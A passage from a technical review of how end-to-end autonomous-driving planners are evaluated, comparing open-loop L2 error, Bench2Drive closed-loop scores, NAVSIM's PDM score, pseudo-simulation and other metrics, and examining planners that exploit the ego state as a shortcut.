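| TCP | 1.67 | 3.45 | 2.56 | 48.47 | 10.0 |
| MomAD | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 60.98 | 29.6 |
| VAD | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 62.29 | 35.0 |
| UniAD | 0.69 | 1.47 | 1.08 | 77.62 | 47.0 |

AD-MLP does badly on this benchmark in open loop as well. *DriveE2E* attributes the contrast with nuScenes to the benchmark's wider range of driving behaviour, and uses this result to help defend open-loop tests on complex scenes.

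The idea is plausible, but AD-MLP's error is too large to be good evidence for it. A planner that knows the car's speed and assumes it will stay constant can be 5 m off after one second only if the car accelerates or brakes at about 10 m/s², which is around the limit of tyre grip. Ordinary driving would not produce an average error that large. The error is closer to what a planner would get by predicting that a car moving at 18 km/h will stay where it is. More likely, AD-MLP was poorly trained or received its inputs in the wrong form. *DriveE2E* describes the training of UniAD and VAD, which both started from models already trained on Bench2Drive, but gives no such details for AD-MLP.

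TCP, the other planner that did badly on both tests, was also at a disadvantage because *DriveE2E* trained it without the expert guidance that its full version uses. A badly trained network will fail almost any test, so its failure is weak evidence about the test. Scoring the simple rule of continuing at the current speed would show directly whether extrapolation fails in these scenes.

For the remaining three planners, the open-loop ranking is misleading. UniAD has the largest L2 error but the highest driving score, 15 points above VAD's. *DriveE2E* also tested UniAD at several stages of its training. The L2 error followed a different trend from the closed-loop scores, while the open-loop collision rate followed the same trend as those scores but fluctuated more. These results suggest that an open-loop test on varied scenes can identify a planner that doesn't work, but they don't suggest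 that it can rank working planners.

The closed-loop ranking is also uncertain, because the other road users replay their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* illustrates three of VAD's failures. In two of them, a vehicle approaching from behind hit the car while it was moving slowly, which is a known problem with replayed traffic. The replay also leaves a gap where the original car was, so a planner that reproduces that car's timing has an advantage, much as it does in an open-loop test.

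### What closed-loop scores leave open

CARLA's images are synthetic. *DriveE2E* trained BEVFormer, the network behind UniAD's BEV grid, to detect vehicles in its simulated images. The network scored 0.632 on simulated images but 0.129 on nuScenes, where the same network trained on real images scored 0.591. Most of the drop may come from differences between cameras, which also cause problems when a network trained on one real car's images is used on another car. Even so, a high CARLA score doesn't show that a planner can interpret a real street.

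The score also depends on the expert that the planner imitates. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two experts three times each on a route where the car in front brakes hard. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, drove identically each time. Think2Drive's speed at the same point on the route varied between runs, with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. Training data from Think2Drive may therefore pair nearly identical scenes with very different target speeds.

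Results also vary between training runs. Hamdan and colleagues trained their best planner three times and reported a driving score of 74.33 ± 0.99 and a success rate of 48.33 ± 3.56%. The 1.36-point gap between the success rates of UniAD and VAD is well below that 3.56-point spread. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive has two protocols that treat slow driving differently, so papers may not use the same rules.

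Planners can also learn shortcuts in closed-loop driving. CARLA planners usually receive target points, which are positions along the route ahead. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that nearly all the leading planners relied on these points to return to their lane. If the car drifts to one side, the next target point is still in the correct lane, so steering towards it brings the car back even if the network ignores the road markings. This can fail in a bend, because a straight line to the target cuts the corner. For a point 20 m away on a curve with a radius of 20 m, the line passes up to 2.7 m inside the centre of the lane.

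Jaeger and colleagues also found that many planners slowed down by averaging between possible actions. As in the green-light example, when a network's prediction is uncertain between going and waiting, it may place its waypoint in between, and the controller then slows the car. This can prevent a collision even if the network hasn't identified an obstacle. The team replaced both mechanisms in a planner called TF++, which beat the previous best driving score on Longest6, another CARLA benchmark, by 11 points.

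Bench2Drive still has a version of the target-point problem. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the default controller can replace a planner's steering with the angle to the target point, so part of the score may not reflect the planned path. The target points also differ between training and testing. The benchmark's comfort measure is also unreliable because it rewards standing still, with a correlation of 0.97.

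### The leading planners in late 2026

The table gives the main Bench2Drive results as of October 2026, mostly from the comparison by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. CLAP-AD, their own method, replaces the planning module of an existing planner.

| Planner | Expert | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFv6 | PDM-Lite | 94.70 | 82.1 |
| TFv6 with CLAP-AD | PDM-Lite | 92.30 | 75.0 |
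| SparseDriveV2 | Think2Drive | 89.15 | 70.0 |
| AlignDrive | Think2Drive | 89.07 | 73.2 |
| CLEAR | PDM-Lite, then reinforcement learning | 86.8 | 69.5 |
| HiP-AD | Think2Drive | 86.77 | 69.1 |
| SimLingo | PDM-Lite | 85.07 | 67.3 |
| VAD with CLAP-AD | Think2Drive | 75.04 | 47.3 |
| UniAD with CLAP-AD | Think2Drive | 74.29 | 49.1 |

Shi and colleagues claimed the best result for CLEAR, but SparseDriveV2, AlignDrive and TFv6 all score higher.

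Several of these planners choose the path separately from the speed. An ordinary waypoint combines the two, so uncertainty about when to go can also disturb the steering. AlignDrive picks a path first and then a speed to suit it. SparseDriveV2 scores paths and speed profiles separately, keeps the best of each and compares their combinations. Sun and colleagues describe a version for NAVSIM with 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles, which give 262,144 possible plans.

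CLAP-AD also changes how the planner learns its speed. It imitates the expert's path but scores each candidate speed for safety. At a red light or stop sign, the score depends on the braking needed to stop at the line:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where $v$ is the candidate speed and $d$ is the distance to the line. At 10 m/s with 40 m to go, the car needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is comfortable. With 10 m to go, it needs 5 m/s². This target depends on the scene and not on whether the expert has already started to brake, so continuing the car's present motion is no longer a way to get the right answer. Training scores for collisions similarly depend on how close other road users come to the planned path.

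With the new planning module and the same expert's recordings, UniAD's driving score rose by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7, so their perception had been good enough to support much better driving. The gain can't all come from the scoring rule. In a test on ten routes, adding the rule to UniAD's original planning module lowered the driving score from 45.12 to 40.50, and the rule helped only with the redesigned module.

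TFv6, the leader, uses a laser scanner as well as cameras. It also learns from an expert, a version of PDM-Lite, that reacts only to what the planner's own cameras can see. This restriction removes the kind of hidden cause that Spencer and colleagues described. If an unrestricted expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the reason for braking isn't in the images, and the car's falling speed may be the best remaining clue. CLAP-AD lowered TFv6's score by 2.4 points. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to PDM-Lite's consistency, since plain imitation works well when similar scenes come with similar speeds.

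Strong closed-loop planners still use the ego state. SparseDriveV2 adds it to the features it uses to score each path and speed profile, and CLEAR receives the car's speed. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps it as an input to a Bench2Drive planner but uses Cheng and colleagues' dropout method, which removes ego-state readings at a rate of 0.5 during training.

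High scores on 150 m routes don't carry over to longer drives. Shi and colleagues tested several planners on longest6 v2, whose routes are 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 hazards each. SimLingo, which had a driving score of 85 on Bench2Drive, scored 13.11 on longest6 v2, while UniAD and VAD scored 4.64 and 3.95. None of the three completed a route successfully. CLEAR's network scored 18.43 after imitation alone and 39.89 after reinforcement learning in the simulator, which raised its success rate from zero to 25%.

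## Offline tests built to resist the shortcut

Running a planner through a CARLA benchmark takes hours, and the planner sees only synthetic images. Several groups have therefore tried to fix the tests that use recorded drives. One of the most widely adopted results is *NAVSIM* (June 2024), which removes scenes that a trivial planner can solve and scores planners with a short simulation instead of L2 error.

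### Removing the easy scenes

NAVSIM's recordings come from OpenScene, a reduced version of nuPlan's data with 120 hours of driving sampled twice a second. On the full collection, a constant-velocity planner, which holds its speed and heading, scores 79 out of 100 on NAVSIM's metric, and the recorded human paths score 91. NAVSIM removes every scene in which the constant-velocity planner scores above 80. It also removes scenes in which the human path scores below 80, since these often contain labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the constant-velocity planner averages about 22 and the human paths 95. About 103,000 of these scenes are for training and 12,000 are for testing. The test set is known as navtest.

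### The PDM score

The planner receives the sensor data, the ego state and the driving command once, and outputs a four-second path. A controller steers a simulated car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner can't revise its plan, so the test is still open-loop.

The software then computes the PDM score, named after the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed:

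$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- $NC$ (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. Being hit while stationary doesn't count.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that PDM-Closed could safely cover, with a maximum of 1.
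- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, continuing at the current speed and heading would soon cause a collision. Otherwise it is 1.
- $C$ (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

In the earlier red-light example, the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the queue is 45 m ahead. Suppose PDM-Closed could safely cover 32 m in four seconds and the minimum allowed time to collision is one second. The human brakes at 1.25 m/s² and covers 30 m, so $EP$ is 0.94 and the score is $(5 \times 0.94 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.97$. A plan that holds 10 m/s covers 40 m and ends half a second from the queue. It gets full marks for progress but none for time to collision, so it scores $7/12 = 0.58$. If the queue were 10 m closer, the plan would hit it and score zero.

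A more cautious plan that stops after 20 m also ends 10 m from the human's final position, but it scores 0.84. The PDM score thus distinguishes a dangerous plan from a merely slow one, even though both have the same final L2 error.

### What the baselines score

*NAVSIM* includes two planners that see neither the road nor the traffic. One is the constant-velocity rule. The other is a small network that receives the car's velocity, acceleration and driving command, much like Ego-MLP. These are the results on navtest, as percentages:

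| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Ego-state network | 93.0 | 77.3 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| LTF (cameras only) | 97.4 | 92.8 | 79.0 | 83.8 |
| TransFuser (cameras and laser scanner) | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

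The ego-state network is 18 points behind UniAD, whereas on nuScenes such a network matched it. NAVSIM therefore does detect a planner that relies on the ego state alone. Most of the gap comes from leaving the road and making less progress. The network avoids at-fault collisions in 93% of scenes, only about 5 points fewer than UniAD. (Putting the network's averages into the formula gives about 56, not 65.6, because its failures tend to fall in the same scenes. The software has to score each scene before averaging.)

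*NAVSIM* also trained TransFuser without velocity and acceleration. This version scored 81.8, compared with 83.3 to 84.4 for three training runs with the full ego state, so TransFuser doesn't depend on these readings for most of its score. But this version takes input from only one moment and can't measure speed from successive images. The small drop may therefore also mean the PDM score tolerates timing errors, which the controller partly smooths out.

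Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. In a comparison in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best planner reaches 93.7, about one point below the human path. Part of the increase comes from training on the metric's components. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* uses simulator scores to teach its planner which candidate paths to prefer. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) optimises a driving reward with reinforcement learning and reaches 91.9. A planner trained this way may be better at scoring well on the metric than at driving, as with PDM-Closed on nuPlan.

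Small differences are even harder to interpret. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *S²Planner*, report a score of 88.03 but warn that it isn't an unbiased test result, because they chose the version of their network that did best on navtest. They decline to claim an advantage over DiffusionDrive, which scored almost the same. The standard deviation of TransFuser's score across training runs was about half a point.

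### A planner that remembers the road

NAVSIM's filter removes scenes that a constant-velocity planner solves, but it keeps some that a planner can solve from the ego state alone. Half a second into the red-light example, a car that held its current speed would still end up dangerously close to the queue, so the filter keeps the scene. But a planner can score as well as the human driver there by extrapolating the driver's braking. The filter may make such scenes a larger share of the test, since it removes so much steady driving.

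Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how far a planner can get with this information and knowledge of the place. They started from DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, and built a version called MemoryDrivoR:

1. They ran DrivoR's image network on earlier drives from the training set and stored the resulting features with the position and heading of the car.
2. At test time, they withheld the current images and retrieved up to ten stored memories from within 20 m of the car, with at most one from each earlier drive.
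3. A small network compressed the memories, and the planning module used them in place of current image features.

The memories can contain the shape of the road, a crosswalk or the fact that a junction is usually busy, but not the current traffic or traffic-light colours.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ego-state network | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
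| DrivoR without cameras | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| MemoryDrivoR | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| PDM-Closed, with exact traffic data | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

Memory recovers 18.2 of the 20.8 points that DrivoR loses without its cameras. MemoryDrivoR even scores higher than PDM-Closed, which is given the exact positions of the traffic.

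Löwens and colleagues found that MemoryDrivoR drives more cautiously than DrivoR, especially where traffic is usually dense. Driving slowly for four seconds avoids many interactions with only some loss of progress. They also looked at scenes in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or crosswalk. In most of them, the human driver had again noticed the need to stop first. The ego state already showed that the car was braking, and the memory of the crosswalk was a cue to keep braking.

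This result shows that a score of 91 on NAVSIM isn't evidence that a planner can react to the traffic in front of it. The camera-based planners may still react well, and knowledge of the road isn't a fault, since many self-driving cars use a map. The same replacement caused much larger drops on Bench2Drive and on RealEngine, another closed-loop test. Löwens and colleagues attribute the difference to closed-loop driving and more demanding situations. On Bench2Drive, the routes are also longer and the initial ego state contains no useful hint.

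### A second look from a new position

NAVSIM's second version is designed to test recovery from mistakes without a full closed-loop simulation, a method that *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) calls pseudo-simulation. The first stage resembles the original test, except that other vehicles react using IDM. In the second stage, the planner produces another four-second path from each of several positions that the car might have reached.

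The researchers prepare these positions in advance, around the human driver's position after four seconds. They are spaced 5 m apart along the road and 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side. 3D Gaussian splatting generates the camera images by representing the recorded scene as a large set of soft coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from a new viewpoint. The main test set, navhard, has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones.

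If the first plan ends at $\hat{x}$ and synthetic scene $i$ starts at $x_i$, the combined score is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i s_{2,i}, \qquad \hat{w}_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_{2,i}$ is the score from start $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Scenes that start near the end of the planner's own path therefore count most. Because the formula multiplies the stages, a planner that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second gets 0.54.

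Each stage uses an extended PDM score (EPDMS), which adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms, and lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. EPDMS ignores a violation that the human driver also committed in that scene, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The number of stages matters when comparing results because, as *SimScale* (2025) points out, researchers also report EPDMS on navtest, which has only the first stage. LTFv6, a newer version of LTF, scores 86.4 on the original navtest measure and 31.9 on navhard.

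To see whether the method tracks closed-loop driving, Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners both with it and in nuPlan's simulator. (Their breakdown by type adds up to 86.) The correlation between the two scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when the method used a single stage. Displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. So the second stage helps, but most of the improvement over displacement error comes from the scoring method. The planners received exact traffic data instead of images, so the experiment didn't test the synthetic views. It also left out traffic lights, lane keeping and one of the comfort terms because nuPlan's closed-loop test doesn't support them.

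The original *NAVSIM* made a similar comparison with 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. The PDM score correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each type of planner. The learned planners included networks with 15 combinations of four inputs, including the ego state. Four inputs have exactly 15 non-empty combinations, so some of these planners probably used the ego state alone.

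Cao and colleagues also claim that pseudo-simulation, unlike ordinary open-loop testing, can evaluate causal confusion. Their procedure only partly supports this. They take the past path and speed for each synthetic start from human driving, and reject any candidate whose speed differs from the human driver's in that scene by more than 1 m/s, or whose acceleration differs by more than 1 m/s². If the human was braking for a queue, the second stage therefore tends to begin with the car braking too, whereas a planner that had ignored the queue would have arrived faster. The new positions test whether a planner can steer back to its lane, but the ego state may still reveal the human's decision.

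Löwens and colleagues' results fit this concern. MemoryDrivoR came close to DrivoR on navhard as well and did better than several other recent camera-based planners.

### Asking people to rate the path

Waymo's end-to-end dataset, WOD-E2E, addresses a different weakness of L2 error: it accepts only the recorded path as correct. The dataset contains about 4,000 segments of rare, difficult driving, each 20 seconds long. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), raters viewed three candidate paths for a scene, along with its camera images, map and surrounding traffic. They rated each path from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, starting at 10 and deducting points. Ratings for the second- and third-ranked paths varied widely, and many third-ranked paths scored below 6.

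The Rater Feedback Score measures how well a planner's path agrees with these ratings. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, it complements displacement error, which papers on the dataset still report. A planner can get credit for waiting when the human driver went ahead, if the raters also thought waiting was reasonable. The low-rated paths show which departures from the human's path are bad.

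Rare events also make extrapolation less useful on average, but the ego state can still reveal part of the answer if the driver has already begun to respond. An ego-only baseline would show how often this happens.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues kept the recorded path as the target but changed how much each error counts. Their idea is that a planner is most likely to fail in closed loop where it is unsure of its output. They run the network several times on the same input while randomly switching off parts of it, and use the variance $u_i$ of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty-weighted error is

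$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\, \mathbb{E}\left[u_i^{\gamma}\,\mathcal{L}_t(a_i,\hat{a}_i)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is an ordinary error such as the squared difference between the expert's action $a_i$ and the planner's action $\hat{a}_i$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the influence of uncertainty, and the weights $\beta_t$ combine several kinds of error.

Suppose that 95% of samples have an error of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while the other 5% have an error and an uncertainty of 1. These hard samples contribute 34% of the ordinary average and, with $\gamma = 1$, 84% of the weighted average.

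Aich and colleagues compared offline errors with driving scores for 82 variants of TransFuser on Longest6, where routes average 1.5 km. These are the strengths of the correlations:

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, using several networks to estimate uncertainty | 0.80 |

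The first two measures had done better in Codevilla and colleagues' simpler CARLA test. The PDM score also correlated less well with driving performance than the uncertainty-weighted error, and less well than it had in nuPlan. Aich and colleagues think the score's assumptions about how other road users behave don't suit CARLA.

The new measure may penalize a confidently wrong planner too little. A network that has learned to continue at its current speed could produce nearly the same output on every run, so its failure to brake would receive little weight. Taking the uncertainty from one fixed network instead of the planner under test would reduce this problem. Aich and colleagues tried that with two networks and got correlations of 0.67 and 0.73, so the measure doesn't seem to need each planner's own uncertainty.

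All 82 planners share one basic design, and some are deliberately damaged copies, so the correlation may not hold for other designs. The correlation would also be overstated if the researchers chose the weights $\beta_t$ using the same 82 planners. They also tested the idea outside simulation, on small remote-controlled vehicles. It worked best in short, staged scenes with traffic lights and crossing toys. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary average error in steering and speed control correlated better with the driving score.

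### Do NAVSIM scores predict driving in CARLA?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026) compared published results across benchmarks. It paired NAVSIM PDM scores with Bench2Drive driving scores for eight planners, and L2 errors with Bench2Drive driving scores for seven. The Bench2Drive protocol used in the L2 comparison includes slow driving in the driving score, while the protocol used in the PDM comparison reports it separately.

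| Planner | L2 error (m) | Driving score, slow driving included | PDM score | Driving score, slow driving separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | – | – |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | – | – |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | – | – |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | – | – |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
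| WoTE | – | – | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| VADv2 | – | – | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| SafeDrive | – | – | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| SparseDriveV2 | – | – | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | – | – | 93.5 | 83.02 |

The study uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the planners. If $d_i$ is the difference between a planner's two ranks and $n$ is the number of planners, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

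For the PDM score, the squared differences add up to 8, which gives $\rho = 0.905$, matching the published 0.90. For L2 error, they add up to 64, which gives $\rho = -0.14$, not the published −0.36. A useful error measure should have a strongly negative correlation, since smaller errors should go with better driving. The corrected correlation is even weaker than the published one, so the conclusion that L2 error shows no significant relation to driving still holds. The negative sign also depends on TCP, which has both the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, the correlation becomes +0.37.

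Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both comparisons. PDM scores rank them in the same order as driving scores do, while L2 errors rank them in the reverse order. Using the same planners makes this a fairer comparison of the two measures, but three planners are very few.

The study also covers only eight planners, so one figure can change the result considerably. It uses a score of 86.5 for Hydra-MDP, but NAVSIM's leaderboard gives 91.3 for the version that won the 2024 challenge. With 91.3, the correlation would fall to 0.71. The lower score is probably right, because the study tried to match the versions tested on the two benchmarks. But the planners still differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, and a Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

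The sample is also too small to show which parts of the PDM score matter. Progress alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while the collision term has a correlation of only 0.45. Multiplying progress by the drivable-area term gives a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full formula. These planners' collision scores range only from 97.8 to 99.5, so a relation between collisions and the driving score would be hard to detect.

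SafeDrive is the clearest exception, ranking third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. The study attributes the lower rank to SafeDrive's cautious driving, which it says incurs penalties for slowness. However, the driving scores in that comparison come from the protocol that reports slow driving separately, so this explanation doesn't fit well.

None of the eight planners relies on the ego state alone, so the correlation doesn't show whether a planner that does would get a low PDM score. The baselines are better evidence. An ego-state network scores about 66 on NAVSIM, well below all eight, and the similar AD-MLP has a driving score of 18 on Bench2Drive, also below all eight. But MemoryDrivoR's 91.1 would place it fourth among the nine on NAVSIM, though the same method does much worse on Bench2Drive.
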